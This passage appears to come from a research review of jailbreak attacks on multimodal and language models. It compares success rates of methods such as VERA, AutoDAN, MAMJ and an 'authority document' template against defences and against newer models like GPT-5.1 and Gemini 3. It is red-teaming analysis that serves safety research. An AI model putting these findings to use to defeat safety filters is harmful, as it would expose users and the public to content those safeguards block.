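The last three rows, unlike the first four, give the share of prompts that got past the defence. The percentages fit about 80 prompts per method, so VERA's 2.5% and GCG's 3.79% under RA-LLM would be two prompts and three, too small a difference to rank the two methods. Lochab and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's 36-point lead over VERA under SmoothLLM to AutoDAN's sturdy handwritten templates, but they still conclude that VERA is competitive or better across all the defences.

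VERA is ahead against the perplexity filter, Circuit Breaker and Llama Guard, while AutoDAN is ahead against SmoothLLM. The RA-LLM defence stops nearly all attacks.

Defences also greatly reduce the success rates of other strong attacks. Cui, Pang and colleagues trained an attacker called MAMJ and tested it on GPT-4o with the *MM-SafetyBench* questions. Four defences lowered its success rate from 82.0% to between 49.2% and 64.2%, and its lead over IDEATOR shrank from 20 points to between 5 and 15. Zhou and colleagues gave a defender the full list of tactics that JPRO draws on, and JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%. VERA and VERA-V also start from a written list of strategies, so a similar experiment would test the claim that VERA is "future-proof".

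All these defences were tested against attacks that were not designed to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences which look strong against fixed attacks often fail once an attacker adapts to them.

### Models newer than GPT-4o

The strongest model in VERA-V's tests is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. VERA's closed targets, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, are older. An August 2026 study by Cui, Pang and colleagues suggests that whether the results carry over to newer models depends on the kind of attack. They ran the same attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with the same attacker model and image generator for every method.

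| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| *MM-SafetyBench* images, one attempt | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| HADES, one attempt | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| VisCo, four rounds | 54.2% | 48.0% |
| IDEATOR, three rounds | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| MAMJ, two rounds | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The templates lose about two-thirds of their successes on the newer model, while the adaptive attacks lose between three and six points. The two models come from different companies, so age may not be the cause. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern: JPRO did no worse on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than on GPT-4o. A template's score on GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to later models, and an adaptive attack's score seems to be a better one.

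MAMJ is also the best evidence that training an attacker still helps against a newer model. It learned only from GPT-4o's answers and then worked on Gemini without further training. But it doesn't test VERA-V's central idea, because it is trained for success and the study doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. Training the attacker's weights accounts for only part of the gain. On GPT-4o, the untrained attacker succeeded on 35.4% of questions. Training alone raised this to 63.2%, automatically improving its written instructions alone raised it to 68.7%, and doing both raised it to 82.0%. In the illegal-activity scenario, MAMJ was no better than IDEATOR on GPT-4o (87.6% against 89.7%). Some of its largest gains came on questions about legal advice and government decisions, where the harm is more debatable.

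A new template can do well on newer models too. *Dressed in Authority* tests whether models lower their guard when a request appears in what looks like an official or scholarly document. These are its results on 500 pairs of photographs and harmful questions:

| Target | Unmodified pair | *MM-SafetyBench* method | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.4% | 7.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 7.8% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
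| Grok 4.1 | 18.6% | 24.4% | 60.2% |

On GPT-4o, the new template had a 66.3% success rate across all 2,500 pairs. Liu and colleagues wrote the attack and built the dataset, and they had to convert the pairs to text for the older method, which may have weakened that method. The judging looks sound, since people counted 69 successes in a sample of 100 and GPT-4o counted 65. The result undercuts the argument that fixed templates are inherently weak against frontier models. FigStep and HADES may fail on these models mainly because developers have had years to respond to those templates. Comparing a 2026 attack only with templates from 2023 to 2025 therefore can't show whether the new attack is a better method or developers have just had less time to respond to it.

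Success rates also vary widely among recent models. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four image attacks on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a success if any of five tries produced a clear and usable answer, and they settled disagreements among three judges in favour of the lower score. An attack that encodes the request in pictures succeeded on 40.9% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent encoding in text. The picture version succeeded on only 8.2% on GPT-5.2, so neither model's score would have been a good guide to the other's. Neither VERA nor VERA-V has a published result on any model of this generation.
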